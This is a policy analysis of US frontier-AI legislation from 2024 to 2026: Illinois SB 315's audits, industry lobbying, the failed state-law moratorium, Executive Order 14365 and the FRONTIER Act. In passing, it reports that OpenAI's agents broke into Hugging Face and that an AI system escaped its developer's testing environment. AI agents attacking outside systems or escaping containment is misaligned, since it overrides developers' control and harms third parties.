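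The audit checks whether a company kept its promises, not whether its model is safe. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, described a company that promises to do A, B, C and D and does all four. The auditor would confirm it, Wisor told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that some published frameworks are too vague to audit because they say, for example, that the company "may" ask outside experts for advice. SB 53 already lets a company protect itself by promising less, and an audit gives it another reason to do so, because a vague promise is harder to break.

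Developers can release models without waiting for the audit, which is the important point for the foreign-rival argument. The audit does cost money and take staff time, and its findings could embarrass a company.

### The trade groups' objections

Most of the opposition concerned the audit. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified for the trade association NetChoice that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) made the same point more moderately and asked Illinois to study the question first, as Virginia had decided to do. CCIA wanted the state to find out whether qualified auditors existed, what standards they would apply, how to keep them consistent and whether they needed licences.

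The objection was serious because the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and nobody had yet settled what those were for frontier AI. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told Capitol News Illinois that legislators had looked into the supply of auditors and found small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the work. The 2028 start date also gives the profession time to develop. Senate Republican leader John Curran at first complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. He became a co-sponsor after amendments set out who could do the audits and what they should include.

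Some of Bos's other criticisms seem to have been about a different bill. She objected to a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a definition of child safety risk, but Levi and colleagues mention neither provision in their account of the law. Didech had a separate House bill that included child-safety duties. When Bos asked Pritzker for a veto a week later, she didn't repeat either complaint.

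She still predicted that frontier development would "move to more hospitable jurisdictions", which she described as a loss of jobs and growth for Illinois. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) warned that the bill would probably lower the state's position in the association's own ranking of innovation-friendly states.

None of these three groups mentioned China. A year earlier, NetChoice had told New York's governor that the RAISE Act risked giving up American leadership in AI and harming national security. But its Illinois letter contains neither claim, although it asked another Democratic governor to veto a bill with a heavier compliance duty than the law New York finally adopted.

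The American Innovators Network, the coalition of start-ups and investors that had fought RAISE, argued that audits would be too expensive for young companies with few lawyers. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, said a $500 million revenue threshold would not protect them. He told Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, that as AI grows, $500 million "is actually not that much money". That may be true, but a company with that much revenue can afford an auditor. Kudon also complained that the audit broke a principle of having three states follow the same framework in the first year. By then, even a committed opponent was defending the framework that California and New York had adopted.

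### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Anthropic's support was no surprise after its endorsement of SB 53. In Illinois it also backed Didech's stricter House bill, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026).

OpenAI had moved much further. In 2024 it had asked Newsom to leave frontier safety to the federal government, and in 2025 to accept European or federal commitments in place of state rules. On 13 May 2026 Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, endorsed SB 315 and told Moore that clear rules on safety and accountability were "increasingly important". She still wanted national standards, but thought laws in Illinois, California and New York were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach". After the signing, in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, she praised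 the audit as the law's most significant addition. OpenAI endorsed the bill two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so embarrassment over that attack cannot explain the endorsement.

OpenAI calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which large states copy one another until Congress adopts what they have in common. Chris Lehane, who wrote the company's 2025 letter about China and the Space Race, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that a common standard would keep the United States ahead in innovation, while a patchwork would slow it down. He had worried about inconsistent rules in 2025 too, but he now used American leadership as a reason for states to pass matching safety laws, including audits, and he did not name China.

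There are reasons to be wary of the change. Earlier in the same session, OpenAI had supported another Illinois bill, which would have let AI companies escape liability for catastrophic harm. Lehane later called that blanket support an oversight and said the company had never backed the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI's president was also still helping fund the super PAC attacking Alex Bores over RAISE.

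Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Politico, in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, that he would have expected OpenAI to fight for an Illinois law without audits, and that its approach there looked like "a deliberate reset". Calvin has little reason to flatter the company, which had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53.

### Why the stricter bill passed

Opponents warned about companies leaving the country in the debate over Utah's bill, which had no audit requirement. If they had used the foreign-rival argument in proportion to how much a law might slow developers, it should have come up more in Illinois, where SB 315 did require audits. Two bills are a small sample, and OpenAI had not yet endorsed SB 315 when Utah's bill stalled, but strictness did not decide the outcome.

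Both bills excluded smaller firms, so that exclusion cannot explain the difference. It probably helped in Illinois, where OpenAI cited the focus on the most capable models as a reason for its support.

A change in public mood explains OpenAI's behavior better than it explains what the two legislatures did. Lehane told Politico that a government role in AI safety "gives confidence to the public", and Politico described the company as hoping to halt or reverse growing opposition to AI. But Fiefia's bill seems to have been popular too, and it still died. In a press release, published by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, he claimed that 90 percent of Utah voters supported it. A sponsor's polling claim may be inflated, but the bill would have been popular even with much lower support.

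Companies' preference for matching laws better explains what happened in Illinois. Lehane said that Democratic states were going to regulate anyway, so the only question was "what kind" of rules they would pass. He did not say that he preferred matching laws to no laws. The preference does not fully explain OpenAI's support, since the audit made Illinois's law less like the others. It does not explain what happened in Utah, whose bill also resembled California's.

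OpenAI's hope for a federal law may explain why it supported the audit requirement in Illinois. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on 3 June, OpenAI asked Congress to build on the three states' laws, and Lehane wrote in July that federal law should also require independent audits. A company that wants a federal law benefits from helping to write a state law that Congress might copy. It also risks little, because Congress could replace the Illinois law before the first audit is due in 2028. But the White House also wanted a federal standard, and it concluded that Utah should pass nothing.

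The White House's opposition is the most convincing explanation for the different outcomes. It mattered a great deal to Republican leaders in Utah and very little to Pritzker, who said at the signing that Congress and the president were unwilling to act because many of them were "captive to special interests". Republican legislators do not seem to have disliked such laws in themselves, since the Utah committee approved Fiefia's bill unanimously and every Illinois House Republican who voted on SB 315 supported it. The Illinois Republicans were in the minority and could not have stopped the bill, so they risked less by voting for it than Utah's Speaker would have risked by defying the White House.

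## The 2025 moratorium attempts and the executive order

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 argued that a single California bill would weaken the country against its rivals. AI companies, members of Congress and President Trump applied the same argument in 2025 to state AI laws in general, most of which do not concern frontier models. The White House spent much of that year trying to block AI laws in every state at once, before telling Utah's legislators in February 2026 that their bill was unfixable.

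### What OpenAI and Google asked for

The Trump administration invited proposals for an AI Action Plan early in 2025, and OpenAI and Google both replied on 13 March. In OpenAI's reply, Lehane (2025) listed American state legislation among China's "strategic advantages". He wrote that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". He meant that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws would mostly burden American companies. He made the same point to Newsom five months later.

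Lehane's evidence was much broader than his request. He counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, without saying how many dealt with frontier models. But he asked for relief only from state rules on "frontier model security", and his one example was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. Companies would earn this relief by voluntarily working with the federal government. He said part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

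In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google also limited its request to frontier models, asking the federal government to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development". It wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition", but named China only in a passage about patents.

Google gave one specific reason why a transparency law might help a foreign rival. In a passage mostly about regulation abroad, it warned that compulsory disclosures could give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting around a model's protections. The risk is real, but legislators can deal with it by letting companies withhold sensitive details. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both let developers publish redacted copies of their safety frameworks.

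### The ten-year moratorium

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, argued for light federal regulation at a hearing on 8 May, saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" (Lima-Strong 2025, in *Transcript*). The first of his two precedents was Europe, whose economy was about as large as America's in 1993 and is now far smaller. He blamed European regulation, but he also credited much of America's growth to shale oil and gas, which is unrelated to technology rules.

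His second precedent was a 1998 law that barred states from taxing internet access and from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce. Cruz called it a ten-year moratorium, though Congress first passed it for three years and then extended it. It was much narrower than the AI moratorium because it left states free to regulate online businesses in other ways.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the proposed moratorium within a week, by 30 votes to 24 along party lines, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), no state or city could have enforced a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce for ten years. Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions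 and Impacts on State Laws* points out that states could still have passed such laws, but they would have had little reason to.

The moratorium had no compute or revenue threshold. Its definition of an automated decision system included ordinary statistical software whose scores or recommendations materially influenced someone's decision. Under the two main exemptions, states could have kept laws whose primary purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, as long as those laws put no special requirements on AI, and could have enforced any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

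Senate Republicans were trying to pass the moratorium through a budget process that needs only a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, and the Center for American Progress thought a plain ban on state laws was unlikely to survive that test. Cruz therefore tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet access. In late June his committee renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and added $500 million in new money. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted the revised text.

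Accounts differed on how much money a state would lose by keeping its AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* reported that Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee insisted only states that took some of the new $500 million would have to stop enforcing them. But according to a critical analysis on the committee's own website, the text would freeze the whole BEAD programme until each state certified that it was complying. The analysis gave the example of Utah, which had been counting on $317 million.

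### The case made for it, and the vote

Sponsors of the moratorium mentioned China often but briefly. Representative Brett Guthrie, who had introduced the moratorium in the House, told a lunch audience in Washington in June, "We have to beat China." He said the United States already had the talent and capital but still needed energy and the right regulatory structure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025). Representative Gus Bilirakis said heavy-handed rules would hand AI leadership to China, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In these remarks, neither man named a state law that was slowing an American developer.

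Most of the moratorium's outside supporters relied on the patchwork argument instead. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects statements from eleven of them, including retailers, manufacturers and chambers of commerce. Several mentioned American leadership, but only the American Innovators Network named China. The network had talked about jobs and start-ups in New York when it campaigned against the RAISE Act in Albany.

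Opposition came from both parties. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, formerly Trump's press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter against the moratorium. More than 260 state legislators also objected. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, planned to work with Democrats on an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Axios' *Budget bill tech provisions fracture Senate* (2025). Support also crossed party lines, though less often. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, favoured a pause, S&P Global reported.

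The opponents were mostly worried about children, artists and the rights of states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, said that states had protected children and entertainers while Congress had failed to act. Cruz tried to win her over with a five-year version that would have spared some child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from AI copies of their voices. Critics pointed out that this version could still have stopped states from enforcing rules that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision.

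Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Cruz said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it, and he named China among those who had "hated the moratorium".

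A senator could accept the foreign-rival argument, believing that state laws slow American developers a little, and still vote this way to keep Tennessee's singers or a victim of fake sexual images from losing legal protection for ten years. But the vote shows that a general appeal to beating China was not enough to persuade most Republican governors, or Blackburn, to give up those protections.

### The defence bill

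House Republican leaders tried again in November, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Trump backed them on 18 November in a post calling for one federal standard. Without it, he wrote, "China will easily catch us in the AI race", according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. David Sacks led a late push to get the provision into the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules.

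The supporters never settled on a public text. According to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), some proposals would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. That would have been easier to defend than the summer's moratorium. On 2 December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. Hawley called it "a terrible provision", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

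Members of the defence committees in both chambers resisted including the provision in the defence bill, even though that bill should have been a good place for an argument about a military rival. They didn't necessarily think the argument was wrong. The committees have to get a huge bill passed every year, so they had good reason to keep out a measure that the Senate had just rejected by 99 to 1.

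### Executive Order 14365

Nine days after Scalise's concession, Trump signed an order aimed at the same state laws. The text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It told federal officials to take several steps:

1. Within 30 days, the attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal rules override it, or that it is unlawful for another reason.
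2. Within 90 days, the commerce secretary had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech.
3. By the same deadline, the secretary had to make states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD money left over after building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider withholding their own discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI laws.
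4. After the list came out, the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal law against deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
5. Two White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. Their draft could not touch state laws on child safety, most rules for data centres, or a state's own use of AI.

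The protections in the last step applied only to the draft law, so the order did not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

The order's disclosure provisions mattered most for frontier laws, because SB 53 works mainly by making companies publish information. A leaked draft of the order criticised SB 53, but the final version named only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted.

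An executive order can't void a state law, because it is an instruction from the president to his own officials. Preemption normally comes from statutes that Congress passes, as JD Supra's *White House Issues Executive Order* explains. OpenAI had accepted this in March, when Lehane wrote in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The new task force could only ask a court to strike a law down. Withholding grants leaves the law valid but makes it expensive for the state to keep.

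Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, promised to fight the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, continued with his own AI proposals despite the order. SB 53 took effect on schedule, three weeks after the order.

### One winner

At the signing, Trump said of the AI competition that "there's only going to be one winner here," probably the United States or China, and that "right now, we're winning by a lot" (quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*). The order referred to a "race with adversaries for supremacy" but did not name China. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), added that American companies should not face restrictions "that their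 international competitors do not face".

Trump's talk of a single winner repeats the dominance doctrine, but he did not explain why the lead would become permanent, as the doctrine requires. His claim that the US was winning by a lot is consistent with his warning three weeks earlier that China would "easily" catch up only if state laws could soon do enormous damage. Trump suggested how they might, saying that companies could not possibly get "50 different approvals from 50 different states". But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to get a state's approval before releasing a model.

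### How far the China claim could justify the breadth

When the Senate voted on the moratorium in July 2025, no state had a frontier safety law in force, so the moratorium would at first have blocked only laws on other subjects. It would later have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and some supporters may have backed it for that reason.

Cantwell's summary of the affected state laws includes limits on software that sets rents, rules for how state agencies buy AI, and laws in Washington, Montana and Arizona on faked videos of political candidates. It also lists provisions in 17 states' privacy laws that let people opt out of automated profiling. Cantwell opposed the moratorium and chose examples that would alarm her colleagues, but a Montana candidate's right to sue over a fake video seems unlikely to delay a training run in California. The closest thing to a frontier rule on her list is a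 California law that makes developers of generative AI publish information about their training data.

A supporter could reply that winning the race depends on how widely a country's AI is used as well as on how good its models are. Cruz said at his hearing that American dominance depended on adoption as well as innovation. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the winner would be the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". On this view, Colorado's discrimination law could affect the race even though it does not address catastrophic risk. If employers and banks use less AI because they fear lawsuits, American developers earn less and have less to spend on their next models.

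This is the best case for a broad moratorium, and it applies to some laws that the narrower argument about developers' speed does not cover. But Smith was talking about adoption abroad, where Colorado's law has little effect. The case also doesn't justify blocking laws on political fakes or intimate images. Supporters would have had to show that hiring or lending rules cost developers enough revenue to affect their research, and the sponsors did not try to show this.

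The exemption for criminal penalties makes the China argument even harder to defend. A state could have kept a rule by replacing its civil fine with a criminal penalty, which most companies would fear more. If the aim was to free American developers from burdens that Chinese companies escape, it makes little sense to exempt the harshest penalties. The exemption makes more sense as a way to reassure legislators who wanted prosecutions over fake sexual images to continue.

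Abiri calls the moratorium "the apotheosis" of the belief that a country should give up regulation to win the race. That description fits the speeches about the moratorium better than its text, since much of what it would have blocked was consumer protection rather than safety oversight. The requests from OpenAI and Google were easier to connect to China because they concerned the companies that build the most capable models.

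### The patchwork argument at its strongest

The patchwork argument doesn't depend on rivalry with China, and it is stronger than the slogan about fifty regimes suggests. A developer usually releases one model for the whole country and can't easily train a separate version for Illinois, so a strict rule in one large state may become the rule everywhere. People in the other states then live under a policy they had no vote on. The White House complained in its fact sheet that the most restrictive states should not "dictate national AI policy", which is a fair argument about democracy as well as cost.

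Differences between laws can be expensive even when each law is reasonable. A company has to find out which definitions apply to it, watch for amendments and train its staff to follow different procedures. Large developers have lawyers for this, but a company with ten employees may not. Representative Jay Obernolte said that without a moratorium "the people we are hurting the worst are the entrepreneurs". Companies also have to spend money tracking bills that might pass, even if those bills later fail.

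Supporters also had a good foreign example in Europe. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that Europe "would never allow its member states" to make their own AI rules, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. If even the European Union, which regulates AI more heavily, thinks a single market needs one set of rules, the same reasoning should apply to the United States.

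The numbers that supporters used do not measure this burden well. The White House cited more than 1,000 state bills, most of which never became law. According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which opposed preemption, states enacted only around 100 measures in 2025. Those measures covered many different subjects, and a law about rent-setting software adds no work for a company that makes chatbots. The fear of fifty regimes also partly conflicts with the fear that the strictest state will set the rules for the whole country, because a developer that follows the strictest rule everywhere has roughly one demanding law to obey.

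For frontier developers, one can now check the prediction against three state laws. California, New York and Illinois each had one by December 2026, and the three share most of their text. A company can meet all three with one safety framework and one set of reporting deadlines. Illinois's audit and the registration duties add work, but none of the laws forbids what another requires. New York's new office could still write rules that make its requirements differ more from those of the other two states.

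The burden is more plausible for smaller companies that sell AI tools for hiring, lending or housing, because laws like Colorado's do apply to them and may differ from state to state. But these companies mostly build on other developers' models and have much less effect on whether the United States stays ahead of China at the frontier. Supporters of the moratorium were therefore combining an argument about regulatory burden that fits smaller companies with an argument about China that fits frontier developers.

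Heather's example also supports replacing state rules with federal ones. The European Union adopted its AI Act in place of separate national rules, whereas the House moratorium would have stopped state enforcement for ten years without any federal rules to replace it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, testified that existing laws on product defects, civil rights and deceptive practices covered many harms from AI. They do, and California's 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on such laws, but Bonta brought it four months after the attack. These laws would not normally require a developer to publish a safety framework before anything goes wrong.

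Guthrie responded in June that "we're not going to substitute something with nothing," explaining that the moratorium only had to last until his committee could write a national standard. But the text he was defending contained no standard and no deadline for writing one.

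## Federal bills and actions in 2026

The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without putting any federal rules in their place. In 2026 the White House, and later a Republican and a Democrat in the House, proposed replacing some state rules with a national standard. The two proposals differed greatly in how strict that standard would be, and Congress had not passed a national standard by the start of December.

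### The White House framework

On 20 March the White House published recommendations for a federal law that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reported. Under the proposal, states could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. They also could not penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. States could still enforce general child-protection laws, including those that cover AI-generated sexual abuse material, according to Biometric Update.

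This argument is about who should regulate AI. It would apply even if state laws slowed nobody down, so it doesn't depend on the foreign-rival argument, and it isn't a reason for federal rules to be light. But the White House wanted light rules. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the White House used the framework to ask Congress to preempt state laws on developer liability and to avoid creating a new rulemaking agency. For frontier developers, the result would have been fairly close to the moratorium.

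Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released the first bill text for a federal framework, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The text covered consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan agreed to do so, and wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities. They released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June.

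The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explained. In exchange, the sponsors offered federal rules taken largely from the states. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's main definitions largely matched those in the state measures, though the draft set penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have given CAISI, the federal centre that tests models, $100 million a year instead of $15 million.

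Obernolte, who had backed the moratorium in 2025, was now proposing to make three Democratic states' safety rules national. Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that he said the draft would ensure that the country "continues to lead the world in AI". He evidently did not think that safety frameworks and incident reports would make the United States lose its lead, at least if the federal government required them.

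Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft. Critics quoted by Roll Call objected that states could not exceed the federal rules even if those rules proved too weak. On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that the freeze would hamper them while AI was advancing quickly. The three-year limit partly addressed the objections, because states would eventually have regained their powers, but that is a long time in AI. Several of the dangers that legislators now discuss barely existed three years ago.

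### The FRONTIER Act's duties and assessors

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more members from each party. It divides developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. These are the main ones in the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026):

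| Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model no later than its release; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| Large | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee; regularly report risks from models used internally |
| Very large | Hire a federally licensed assessor to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

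The bill is stricter than SB 53 in two respects. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not protect itself by promising very little. Developers would also have to report a loss of control over a frontier model even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which fell outside California's definition. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that same week as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

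The bill calls the licensed assessors independent verification organisations. They would judge whether a company's promises and safeguards were good enough, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company has kept its promises. The assessors would have access to unredacted records and to staff, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months.

If an assessor found a weakness, it would recommend a fix. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor would have another seven to say whether it considered the response adequate. The bill itself does not require the developer to adopt the fix, but the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and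 the developer had failed to act.

The bill would treat safety measures as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. It doesn't list which benefits count, so a developer could argue that staying ahead of China is one of them. An assessor would then have to decide how much a lead of a few weeks is worth.

No developer in any tier would need approval from an official or an assessor to release a model. A large developer would have to register before building or operating a frontier model, but registration mainly involves naming its owners and offices. These duties would take staff time, and the assessments could be expensive, but they would not normally delay a launch.

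### Emergency orders

Section 8 contains the power most likely to delay a model. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The Secretary could begin by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, which would last at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, though the Secretary could skip that step if the danger was too imminent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of that request. A final order would require a written finding of fact and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

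Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A developer could therefore lose about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

No state frontier law gives an official this power. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, calls it a "unique provision". Yet the sponsors presented the bill as good for American competitiveness. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte said the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", and Houchin said innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". None of the six sponsors named China or gave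 evidence for these claims. They were supporting a federal safety law with an argument that opponents had used against state ones.

### What Section 9 would bar

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, of its safety test results, or of a model's characteristics where they bear on those risks;
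- outside audits and assessments of that work, including any duty to obtain registration or approval in order to develop or release a model;
- reports to a government about safety incidents, such as stolen model weights or a loss of control.

States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors, decide how their own agencies buy and use AI, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue because it relies on general laws.

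The word "new" is ambiguous. If it meant duties that states create after Congress acts, SB 53 would survive. But the sponsors intend the clause to target SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The clause would displace most of what those laws require, including safety frameworks, incident reports and Illinois's audit. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

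Read literally, Section 9 would bar the disclosure duties that states have enacted, but it doesn't clearly bar a law against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because such a law would not have to involve disclosure, audits or incident reports. That prohibition was the most contested part of SB 1047 and of the original RAISE Act. A court might still strike down such a law for conflicting with the federal scheme, but companies couldn't count on Section 9 to protect them from the strictest state proposals.

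States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue a developer for breaking the federal rules, though a later federal suit over the same violations would pause the state's case.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, acknowledged that the sponsors had addressed some of the critics' concerns about the June draft. But he objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for assessors would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support his objection. Large developers would have a year to publish a framework, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. The largest developers would not need an assessor until a year after the first assessor with room for a client got its licence. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days, the requirement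 would take effect about eighteen months after the law passed, at the earliest.

Carson also pointed out that the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, whereas the June draft's freeze would have lasted three years. The Act would, however, take less power from the states than the draft would have. Congress could fix the timing problem fairly easily by leaving each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

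### Trahan's floor and the midterms

By September the bill was still in the two House committees that received it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Late that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms concerned electricity costs. Democrats then won both chambers, taking at least seven Republican seats in the Senate and more than two dozen in the House, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026).

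Broadband Breakfast reported that on 19 November Trahan published a new summary calling for floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. The federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline, but developers would have to follow any state audit requirements stricter than the federal ones.

A floor would address the fear that Congress might replace good state laws with weak federal ones. It would do much less to reduce the patchwork of state laws, because New York or Illinois could keep adding duties that developers would have to meet. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, which is difficult when it is stricter on audits but weaker on deadlines. Companies would probably litigate these comparisons. OpenAI wanted Congress to turn the states' common rules into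 a single national standard, but a floor would set a national minimum that states could add to.

Democrats have a good bargaining position because the state laws stay in force if no federal bill passes. They will also control the committees and the floor from January. The FRONTIER Act expires when the current Congress ends that month, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Axios forecast in June that a Democratic House would probably use the party's own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal, but at the end of November Broadband Breakfast still described the FRONTIER Act as the leading bill.

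Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president still has to sign any bill. Early projections gave Democrats up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. At those totals, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Trump has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws, so he would have an obvious reason to refuse to sign a bill that protects the strictest of them.

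*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) is more optimistic. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption, to pass in the first few months of 2027. He thinks Trump might sign it because the election defeat could weaken the influence of his advisers and because AI companies are softening their opposition. He also notes that Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked Alex Bores, lost the only competitive race it entered on election night. These are good reasons to think Congress will pass some bill, but they are weaker evidence that Trump will sign it, and Hashim himself says that nothing is certain with Trump.

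### What the executive order achieved

Trump's December 2025 order had very little effect on frontier AI laws. The Commerce Department missed its deadline for listing "onerous" state laws, according to MultiState. Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that legislators in both parties were still passing AI laws six months after the order.

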